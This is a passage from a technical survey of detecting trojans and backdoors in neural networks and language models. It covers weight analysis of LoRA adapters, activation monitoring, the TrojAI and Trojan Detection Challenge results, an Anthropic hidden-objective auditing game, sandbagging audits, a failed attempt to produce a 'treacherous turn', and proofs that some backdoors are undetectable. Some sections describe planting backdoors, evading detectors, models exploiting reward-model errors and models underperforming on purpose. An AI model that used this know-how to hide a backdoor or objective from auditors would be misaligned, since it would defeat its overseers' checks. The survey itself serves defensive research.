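Other work on weights shows a similar problem at larger sizes in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people distribute separately from the base model. For each matrix it modifies, an adapter stores two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the change to the base weights. An auditor who has the adapter therefore has the weight difference.

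*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Khilar points out that detectors of this kind need labelled adapters for calibration, in one case 400 clean and 100 poisoned ones for each base model. They also classify an adapter as clean or poisoned without identifying the trigger.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a simpler statistic on adapters of two sizes. The adapters detect prompt injections, which are instructions that try to hijack a language model. A trojan made them label injections as harmless when the text cited a particular internet standard. The statistic is the standard deviation, across all the matrices an adapter modifies, of the average size of the change:

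$$s=\mathrm{std}_m\!\left(\frac{\lVert B_mA_m\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}}\right)$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA, and the denominator corrects for the matrix's dimensions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, s perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, but its AUROC was only about 0.64 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

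The decline is mostly due to a weaker signal. Poisoning raised s by only about a ninth as much in the larger model as in the smaller one, while the random variation among clean adapters roughly doubled. The increase therefore fell from about four standard deviations of s among clean adapters to about a quarter of one. In the larger model, an adapter's random starting values affected s more than whether it contained a trojan, and none of the study's 19 weight statistics had an AUROC above 0.70. TrojAI also found that weight analysis worked less well on large, complex models.

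The researchers also used activation patching on one of the smaller adapters to check whether the trojan needed the weights that changed most. For triggered inputs, they replaced the output of one type of matrix with its output in a clean adapter, four consecutive layers at a time. The attack success rate before patching was 73 per cent.

| Type of matrix | Average growth with poisoning (per cent) | Lowest attack success after patching (per cent) |
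|---|---|---|
| First MLP matrix ("gate") | 2.91 | 10 |
| Last MLP matrix ("down") | 1.87 | 3 |
| Attention value matrix | 0.40 | 47 |

The weight changes correctly suggested that the MLPs mattered more than the attention values. The researchers conclude that the "down" matrix has a stronger causal role than the "gate" matrix, although it grew less. But the "down" matrix produces the MLP's final output, so patching it also replaces the effects of the "gate" matrix in the same layer, and the experiment can't show which matrix's own weights matter more.

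### Using the weights to choose what to monitor

A weight difference can also tell an auditor which activations to watch. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used singular value decomposition, which splits the difference for each matrix into separate directions ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each u_i is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output, and σ_i is the strength of that change. At each layer, the method takes the 20 strongest directions from the matrix that produces the attention output and the 20 strongest from the MLP's last matrix. A trojan is likely to affect some of these directions if it was a prominent part of the fine-tuning.

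The method then runs the suspect model on ordinary conversations and records the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. If the similarity at any token in a new conversation falls outside one of these ranges, the method raises an alarm. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or payload, but does need the base weights and a large sample of normal traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan used about 50,000 conversations.

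They also derived a limit on false alarms. If the conversations are independent samples from the same source, each of n conversations is equally likely to contain the largest value for a direction. The newest one therefore sets a new maximum with probability 1/n, and a new minimum with the same probability. For t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most approximately

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

With 1,160 directions and 50,000 conversations, the limit is about 4.6 per cent. Measured rates in the trojan experiments were below 1 per cent.

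The payload in these experiments was compliance with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan report that the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered conversations, but for one type of model in their results it flagged only 67 per cent. They suggest that the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were too common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal range. In a repeat with unusual trigger words, the share flagged before the model answered rose from 27 to 53 per cent, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67 to 70 per cent. Common trigger words are therefore probably not the whole explanation.

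Using separate weight directions was more reliable than measuring the overall size of the activation change from the base model. On five models with trojans planted during training on human preferences, the weight directions flagged at least 98.7 per cent of triggered prompts, while the overall size flagged between 11.5 and 97.4 per cent. Safety training had also changed the activations, and the overall size could not separate that change from the trojan's effect.

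The directions also reflect harmless effects of training. In an ordinary Qwen model, 26 of them concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the OLMo and Llama models. Qwen did use emoji more often than the other models, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts. An auditor who finds an unfamiliar direction still has to work out whether it comes from a trojan or a deliberate change in style.

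Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method cannot reveal a trojan if none of the conversations contains the trigger. This limits its use in audits before release, as it does for other activation detectors.

### What a reference model buys

Zhong and Raghunathan tested how much the base model helps by repeating their experiment without subtracting it. The table shows the share of triggered prompts flagged in the same five models. Without subtraction, the false-alarm rate was about 10 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for the original method.

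| Model | Base weights subtracted (per cent flagged) | No subtraction (per cent flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 41.2 |
| 4 | 100 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

In models 1 and 4, the version without subtraction flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary ones. An auditor with only the suspect model's weights would not know in advance whether the method would work on that model.

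A reference model close to the suspect works better than a distant one. Khilar compared three references for models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The reference in the first row is a twin that had the same random seed as the suspect but learned honest answers. That row uses standardised scores while the others use raw scores, so the choice of reference does not explain the whole difference between the rows.

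| Reference | Rank of "protocol" in three models | Rank of "Zen" in three models |
|---|---|---|
| Honest twin | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Another clean fine-tune | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 |
| Base model only | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 |

Only the developer is likely to have a clean twin of the suspect model. An outside auditor can more easily make clean fine-tunes of a public base model, and Khilar found that these don't have to be trained on the suspect's task. Here, the base model alone was enough to narrow the search to a short list, but the result for the 1.5-billion-parameter model suggests that this may not work on larger models.

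A reference also helps when an attacker changes the weights directly. In November 2026, Microsoft found that small weight edits can implant a trojan and that detecting it reliably requires the original weights, according to Help Net Security.

Sometimes no suitable reference model exists. The supplier may not disclose which base model it used, or may have trained the suspect model from scratch. The Gaperon trojans entered during pre-training, so an auditor would need a second model pre-trained without the poison. Training one would be expensive, and its weights would differ throughout from the suspect model's because of random variation in training. If the base model already contains the trojan, subtracting its weights can remove the evidence, since the same trojan is in both models. In these cases, the auditor has to rely mainly on running the suspect model and searching for inputs that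 change its behaviour.

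## Tests in which the auditor does not know the trojan

Researchers who plant a trojan can adjust a method until it finds what they know is there. Most of the studies so far have this weakness to some degree, even when the method never receives the trigger. A blind test avoids it by giving the auditor models that someone else prepared. TrojAI ran the largest set of such tests. Its testers trained 19,264 models and put trojans in about half of them.

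### How the TrojAI rounds worked

Each round covered one kind of model, such as image classifiers, malware detectors or language models. Reese and colleagues describe how the testers published some models labelled as clean or trojaned and kept the rest on a server at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams submitted their detectors as finished programs, which the server ran without an internet connection. For each hidden model, the detector had to return a probability that the model was trojaned. Team members could not look at the hidden models, which prevented cheating but also kept them from applying the judgement a human auditor would use.

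The detectors had full access to the weights, and the teams could train them on labelled trojans made by the same process as those in the test. A real auditor has no such examples. The testers reduced this advantage over time by publishing fewer models, from 1,000 in the first image round to 12 in the first round on large language models. In some later rounds they released only one clean model and one trojaned model.

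At first, TrojAI ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability, the penalty for that model is

$$-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

Always answering 0.5 gives an average log-loss penalty of 0.69. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a trojan, the penalty is 2.3. At 0.999, the penalty is 6.9, although both answers wrongly classify the model as trojaned. One detector had an AUROC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but an average penalty of 6.19 because it was very confident when it was wrong.

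Teams responded by adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. In one round, a team limited its detector's output to two probabilities, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's best cross-entropy. Another of its submissions separated clean from trojaned models better, with an AUROC of 0.992 compared with 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy. TrojAI later made AUROC its main measure.

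The testers also ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although some teams' later detectors transferred better. A high score in one round was therefore limited evidence that a detector would work on models prepared differently.

### Reading weights and searching for triggers

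Two types of detector dominated. Weight analysis trains a classifier on statistics of the weights. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, searches for an input that sets off the payload. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

The table compares the best AUROC that teams reported for each family in three image rounds. The figures come from different teams' accounts, so small differences mean little.

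| Round | Published models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Weight analysis was very good in the first two rounds and much worse in the third. One version, a linear classifier applied directly to the weights, scored only 0.51 to 0.56 in the third round. The models in the first object-detection round used two architectures and a single dataset, so a classifier could learn what normal weights looked like. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and architectures.

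Trigger inversion had a different problem: it was too slow. An object detector can find many objects in one image, and a search has to cover which object to change, what to change it into and where to put the trigger. Existing methods took about 50 hours per model on average, while the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University built ODSCAN, which took a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the candidate boxes in an image, then quickly narrows the search to the most promising ones.

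Trigger inversion can also confuse planted triggers with natural weaknesses. In some clean object detectors, certain patches change the output more than half the time. The patches that ODSCAN recovered for planted triggers often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Success rate alone could not separate the two, so ODSCAN also had to use the model's confidence in each detected object.

### Why weight analysis weakened in large networks

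Reese and colleagues suggest several reasons why trojans are harder to detect in larger networks. A large network can implement a trojan through small, inconspicuous changes to many weights. It also has more spare capacity when its ordinary task is simple, which makes the trojan's changes hard to distinguish from variation in weights the task barely uses. With a larger network, the auditor has more statistics to compute, and a classifier needs more example models to learn which of them matter, but TrojAI supplied fewer examples as the models grew.

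One team held the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection was less accurate on larger models. The comparison is imperfect because the larger models also had different architectures, and trojans are easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

Training history also mattered, because subtracting a reference model's weights works best when the suspect was fine-tuned from that model. Models trained from different random starting points can contain the same hidden units in a different order, which changes the weight matrices without changing the network's behaviour.

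One remedy is to sort the weights in each matrix before comparing models. On image models from an earlier contest, all trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that recognise traffic signs. But sorting discards the position of every weight, and it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one set of fine-tuned models whose units were already aligned.

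### Perfect scores on a few language models

In the first round on large language models, in April 2024, Purdue's team reached an AUROC of 1.00 with BAIT, the trigger-inversion method that reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the payload's first token, adds it after a set of ordinary prompts and averages the model's predictions across them. In a trojaned model, the memorised payload remains likely whatever the prompt, while a clean model's likely continuations usually vary from prompt to prompt.

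A team led by SRI International, a research institute, also scored 1.00. It generated text from each model and looked for sequences in which the beginning x makes the ending y unusually predictable:

$$MS(x,y)=P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability of y after x divided by the probability of y in general. If a sentence has a probability of one in a billion on its own but 0.9 after a certain phrase, the ratio is 900 million. Multiplying by P(x,y) favours sequences the model is likely to produce.

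These results cover only 12 hidden models. If half were trojaned, a detector that scored models at random would separate them perfectly about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models are too few to establish how often a detector would fail. Every trojan also had a fixed trigger and a fixed payload, which suits both methods.

TrojAI included trojaned models in this round only if every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers later used 12 models with less reliable trojans to retest the four detectors that had perfect scores. Some did much worse, and the worst fell to about chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05 when attack success was low.

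Reese and colleagues still describe finding trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem. Their largest models had 9 billion parameters, and they expect triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation to defeat the existing methods.

### Recovering the planted trigger

TrojAI's detectors only had to determine whether a model was trojaned. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, teams had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. The organisers fine-tuned a language model to contain 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. Teams received the weights, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to recover the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days of computing on one high-end processor.

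Recall measured how closely a team's guesses matched the planted triggers. For payload i, let Y_i be the set of planted triggers and X_i the set of guesses:

$$\text{Recall}_i=\frac{1}{\lvert Y_i\rvert}\sum_{y\in Y_i}\max_{x\in X_i}\mathrm{BLEU}(x,y)$$

BLEU scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of words they share. Each planted trigger was compared with the guess most like it. A separate score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when the model was prompted with a guess.

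The winning team had a REASR of 0.987 but a recall of only 0.167. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because ordinary sentences share some words with the triggers by chance. Five existing search methods scored between 0.077 and 0.131, lower than the random sentences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best recall was only 0.027 above the random baseline.

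The contest ranked teams by the average of the two scores, which gave them little reason to look for the planted triggers. The winner averaged 0.577, and a team with equally effective prompts but a recall of 0.14 would have averaged 0.564.

Finding a prompt that works is easier than finding the planted trigger because a great many strings can force a model to produce a given text. Most teams had a REASR close to 1, and even simple evolutionary searches, which repeatedly alter strings and keep the best ones, were enough. These searches favour the strings that make the payload most likely, and the planted trigger was often not the best string even among its close neighbours. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, the search moved away to a more effective string. They tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

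The organisers trained the final models to respond more specifically to the planted triggers, but this helped only slightly. Khilar suggests in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that planting one trigger may make similar phrases work too, which might make it impossible in principle to recover the exact string. That would not explain the low recall here, since near copies of the planted triggers would have scored well.

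When the auditor has chosen the payload in advance, finding a prompt that produces it is also weak evidence of a trojan, because searches can force unwanted text from untampered models. Judging a string by its probability does not solve this problem. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) found that some harmless sequences looked as suspicious as triggers, and that weakly learned trojans were hard to distinguish from them. Detecting a larger share of triggers therefore tended to increase false alarms.

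One team found a prompt for a payload much faster when it started the search from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, a shortcut that may help future auditors. The trojans may therefore have something in common inside the model, although nobody in the contest identified what.

### Whether people can recognise the trigger

A recovered trigger is more useful if a person can tell what it is. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues built a benchmark to test this. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier and measured whether pictures produced by interpretability tools helped people identify the triggers. They also tested tools that highlight the parts of an image that influence the classifier's answer, and these often failed to pick out the trigger even in images that contained it.

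A 2024 competition used the same 12 trojans, which the competitors knew, and added four secret ones. One hundred people looked at each method's pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

TrojAI's testers entered a method called FEUD, which had the second-highest average recognition rate. It searches for a patch that produces the attacker's label, then has one model describe the patch in words and another redraw it as a more natural picture. The table groups FEUD's results on the 12 known trojans by trigger type, with four trojans in each group.

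| Type of trigger | Attack success rate (per cent) | Average recognition (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 92 to 98 | 59 |
| Style applied to the whole image | 82 to 100 | 12.5 |
| Object in the scene, such as a fork | 31 to 43 | 63 |

People did no better than chance at recognising style triggers, although these trojans worked very reliably. FEUD searched for a patch, which cannot represent a jaguar-skin texture over a whole image. It described the trigger for that trojan as a dog standing in grass. The attacker's target label was vizsla, a breed of dog, so FEUD had probably drawn the target class instead of the trigger. Most other entries also did badly on style triggers.

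The survey participants did not know the answers, but the competitors could develop their methods on the 12 known trojans. Only the four secret trojans tested whether competitors could discover trojans they did not already know, and Reese and colleagues give no recognition scores for those four.

### A hidden objective instead of a trigger

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The language model first learned about these errors from documents and was then trained to exploit some of them. It also exploited others, though training had not rewarded it for doing so. Four teams had to find out what was wrong with the model.

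Three teams with access to the weights and the training data uncovered the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not succeed. Because it lacked both the weights and the data, the game does not show which of the two it needed.

Unlike a trojan, the hidden objective produced unwanted behaviour in many ordinary conversations, so the teams could observe that behaviour without guessing a secret phrase. They had to work out what the odd behaviours had in common. Because there was no single trigger to remove from a prompt, they also had no obvious matched pair of prompts for activation patching. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the same kind of game to models that deliberately underperform on tests.

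### Access, internal tools and circuits

All the successful teams in these tests had more access than a chat window provides, but not all of them needed interpretability tools. BAIT uses only the probabilities of output tokens, and has also been run on three OpenAI models through the company's public interface. SRI's score for memorised sequences also uses output probabilities. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, access to the weights made searches efficient but did not help anyone recover the planted triggers reliably.

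Internal measurements were more useful for classifiers. Purdue's PICCOLO, which ranked first in two TrojAI rounds on text classifiers, searches for words that might belong to a trigger. The words it finds often do not set off the payload by themselves, so PICCOLO examines how the network represents each word and whether the network's classification depends heavily on that representation. In tests on 3,839 models, its AUROC was around 0.9.

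Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, comes closest to joining detection with intervention. It takes a candidate trigger that turns images of class V into class T, and checks whether the trigger is just a natural feature of T:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes V from T. Copying these neurons' activations from T images into V images must change the answer to T, and copying them the other way must change it to V.
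2. Find the corresponding set for V images with and without the candidate trigger.
3. If the two sets overlap substantially, treat the trigger as natural and discard it.

Suppose two people's photographs differ only in the nose. A patch that works by adding the second person's nose uses the same neurons as the natural difference, so Ex-Ray would not count it as a trojan. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of the neuron-stimulation method ABS by 17 to 41 per cent and that of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent.

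This is activation patching without prior knowledge of the trigger, but it does not isolate a circuit. It identifies neurons in one layer without tracing how they detect the trigger or what they pass on. None of these contests required a circuit. Teams were scored on a probability in TrojAI, on strings in the Trojan Detection Challenge, and on human recognition in the image competition, so isolating a circuit would not have raised their scores.

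TrojAI's testers used sparse autoencoders to look for a trojan inside a question-answering model, but they already knew the trigger, "playfully". They trained an autoencoder for each of the model's 12 layers and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the features active on neutral words, such as a year, with and without the trigger in the text. A trojan feature should make this overlap smaller in the trojaned model than in a clean one. The overlap was smaller in several layers, but the same happened when the testers compared harmless texts, so they could not conclude that they had found the trojan. In the blinded trial with the astrology trigger, autoencoder features led an auditor to the answer, but he already knew the payload.

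### How realistic planted trojans are

These tests are easier than a real audit in some ways. Maloyan and colleagues point out that a competent attacker would not give the defender a list of payloads, examples of triggers or the model from before the attack. TrojAI's published examples also gave detectors a sample of the attacker's habits. Other rules made the tests harder than a real audit, in which the auditor could spend more than ten minutes on an important model and read its answers.

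Testers also tend to choose reliable trojans, because they need to know that a trojan works before they can count missing it as an error. But an attacker whose model will receive millions of prompts may accept a trojan that works one time in five. Such a trojan can require less poisoned data, and the results on unreliable language-model trojans suggest that some detectors would miss it.

A real attacker would also test a trojan against known detectors. A TrojAI team at Indiana University did this with an attack called GRASP, which alters how quickly a model's output changes around triggered inputs. Gradient-based searches no longer found the trigger, but the trojan still worked. TrojAI's hidden models were a fixed set, so its scores do not measure how well detectors would work against an attacker who keeps adapting.

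Behaviour that arises without an attacker may differ from planted behaviour. TrojAI's testers tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while watched and pursues another aim once it is safe to do so. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in simple environments that rewarded this behaviour, but the agents did not develop it. Similar behaviour was easy to instil with poisoned data or by having agents imitate examples. The agents were small, so the failure is weak evidence about whether more capable systems could develop such behaviour themselves. Because no turn emerged from reinforcement learning, the testers had only planted versions to study and could not check whether one that developed through ordinary training would leave the same traces.

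## What theory proves about the limits of detection

When a detector misses a trojan in a test, a better detector might still find it. A proof can apply to every possible detector, as long as its assumptions hold. In this field, the important assumptions concern how the attacker plants the trojan, what the auditor can examine and how much computation the auditor can use.

### Trojans that no efficient auditor can detect

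In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by slightly changing its details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

To define "undetectable", let h be an honestly trained model, h̃ a trojaned one, and A the auditor's program, which outputs 1 when it judges a model to be trojaned. The auditor's advantage is

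$$\big\lvert \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big\rvert$$

An advantage of 1 means perfect detection, and 0 means the auditor does no better than guessing. The trojan is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient program shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

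Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a trojan so that an auditor who can only query the model cannot find even one input on which the trojaned and original models differ. Examples of triggered inputs don't help the auditor create new ones. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem needs no other assumption and applies to every training procedure.

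An auditor with the weights might notice this trojan, since the theorem doesn't require the attacker to hide the added component. But the auditor still could not find an input that triggers it.

A guarantee against auditors who hold the weights is stronger, because they can run every test available to someone with query access and many others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two narrow types of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features:

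- For networks that use cosine functions, known as random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. These involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and they are the basis of much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.
- For networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of deciding whether random-looking data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

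In both cases, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, so a client who checked the data and the code would find nothing wrong.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker edits the weights of the final, fully connected layers. The theorem again assumes that sparse PCA is hard, and that the original classifier usually scores its chosen label above the others by a clear margin.

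A pretrained model has only one set of weights, so the proof needs a definition of an honest model to compare with the trojaned one. It uses the original model with a small amount of random noise added to some weights. This noise provably almost never changes the model's answers. No efficient auditor can reliably distinguish the trojaned model from this noisy but harmless one, even with the original weights for comparison. The auditor could still reject the model, because an honest supplier would rarely have a reason to add such noise.

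The guarantee applies in the limit of very wide layers, and the networks in the experiments did not always meet it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 86.8 per cent for the noisy reference models and 78.3 per cent for the trojaned models, so an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could have caught many of the trojaned models with an ordinary accuracy test. The vision transformer is more worrying because its accuracy fell only from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent, while the attack succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. Across all the networks, three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12.

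These results would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve the underlying problem. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a form of undetectability that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computation. They compared the probability distributions of all the weights that honest and tampered training could produce. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, so it limits the advantage of every detector. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, this distance is at most about

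$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, it would be about 0.01. An auditor who received an honest or a tampered model with equal probability would then guess correctly at most 50.5 per cent of the time.

The theorem covers deep networks only if the first layer's weights are random and never trained, the later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range. It does not apply to ordinary language models, because they learn their first layer.

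The trojan also differs from the others in this literature because it has no payload of the attacker's choosing. The attacker knows a secret pattern z that can be added to any input x with very little effect on the output of the model M:

$$\lVert M(x+z)-M(x)\rVert\le\delta$$

where δ is very small. This could make a system treat two quite different images as a match. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find a pair of inputs that match so closely.

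An auditor with unlimited computation could find such a pair by trying every possibility. Finding one would not prove tampering, because honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, although nobody knows where they are. The attacker's advantage is knowing one of the weaknesses that the network would probably have had anyway.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the earlier result for random Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that the key gives its owner more power than others, and someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that work even better than those made with it.

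The closest result for language models is in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting a program so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the result requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated components, and that the method is far too inefficient for practical use.

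### Poisoned data and the search for a universal detector

These theorems all assume an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or builds part of the model directly. Someone who can only plant documents on the web can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone could make a backdoor this hard to detect, because the spectral signatures method can find traces of poisoning.

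*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a different kind of limit, which does apply to poisoned data and ordinary training. It concerns universal detectors, which must work without any assumptions about the attacker's method. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean and poisoned data, even if it is given the training set and the exact distribution of clean data.

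With K possible examples, universal detection requires a minimum number N of training examples. When K is very large, the bound is approximately

$$N\ \ge\ \sqrt{\beta K\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

Here α is the error rate the auditor will accept, and β sets how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for no restriction. For black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, there are K = 2¹⁰⁰ possible images. With α at 5 per cent and β at 0.1, the training set would need more than 500 trillion images.

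Detecting poison may still be possible in practice, because the theorem covers every mathematically possible combination of clean and poisoned data, most of which no auditor will ever meet. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a successful detector must make assumptions about the attacker, whether or not its designers state them. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is a small patch. Pichler and colleagues also criticise how researchers test detectors, since almost all the defences they reviewed were evaluated only on trojaned models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones.

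### Checking one input at a time

An auditor who cannot decide whether a model is trojaned may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this easier task, which is also the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection. They describe it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from a given class.
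2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a trojaned function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which pair it is.

The random trigger gives the defender a chance of detecting the trojan. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could make the original function look trojaned and the trojaned one look normal, and the defender could not tell which was which.

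The defender's chance of winning depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider functions that assign 1 to every number at or above some threshold and 0 to the rest. They can give a single point either label, but none can assign 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. Functions that assign 1 to every number inside some interval and 0 to the rest can label two points in all four ways. They cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in order, so their VC dimension is 2.

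If d is the VC dimension, the best possible probability of winning for a defender with unlimited computation is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore does well when the trojan affects far less than 1/d of inputs. With d = 1,000 and a trojan that changes one answer in a million, the constants in the proof allow the defender to fail about 1.5 per cent of the time.

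The winning strategy uses the suspect function to label a small random set of inputs, then applies a learning algorithm to those examples to predict the output on the input being tested. Because the trojan affects so few inputs, the random set probably contains none of them, and the prediction reflects normal behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh sets, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. Haselhorst and colleagues used a similar idea when they trained a reference model to match a suspect model on ordinary prompts.

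The guarantee is of little direct use for large networks. A network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters, and if the VC dimension were a billion, the theorem would give no guarantee for a trigger that appears in one input in a million. The learning algorithm in the proof also takes exponential time.

### Learning, defence and obfuscation

With limited computation, defence depends on how easy the functions are to learn. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can use labelled examples to find a function that is very probably almost correct. Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm in the same voting strategy.

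A class of functions can be easy to defend but hard to learn. A large collection of random functions is almost impossible to learn, since answers on some inputs give no information about the others. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find one that closely imitates the original, and defence is trivial. The proof assumes that every program has access to a shared random function, an idealisation that cryptographers often use. Whether the same holds for a more natural class is an open question.

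Christiano and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits noticeably better than by guessing, even with the complete circuit and the triggered input. This class can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length.

No single efficient method can therefore protect every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, although a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that information about how the function was made could help the defender. In their proof, the defender would win easily if they had the secret key used to build the function.

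### Why inspecting a decision tree is enough

A defender can protect a decision tree without any learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. If every input is equally likely and no path repeats a test, a leaf that is k tests deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. The defender counts the tests the tree applies to the suspicious input and flags the input if there are too many.

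To see why this works, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in the original tree and after b questions in the trojaned tree. All inputs that reach both of these leaves get different answers from the two trees. They make up at least a share 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, and the trees may differ on at most a share ε, so

$$2^{-(a+b)}\le\varepsilon$$

If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, then a + b must be at least 40, so at least one of the two paths must have 20 or more questions. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has a path that long with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the trojaned tree. A defender who flags every input whose path there has 20 or more questions will miss at most about 0.1 per cent of triggers and wrongly flag at most about 0.1 per cent of ordinary inputs.

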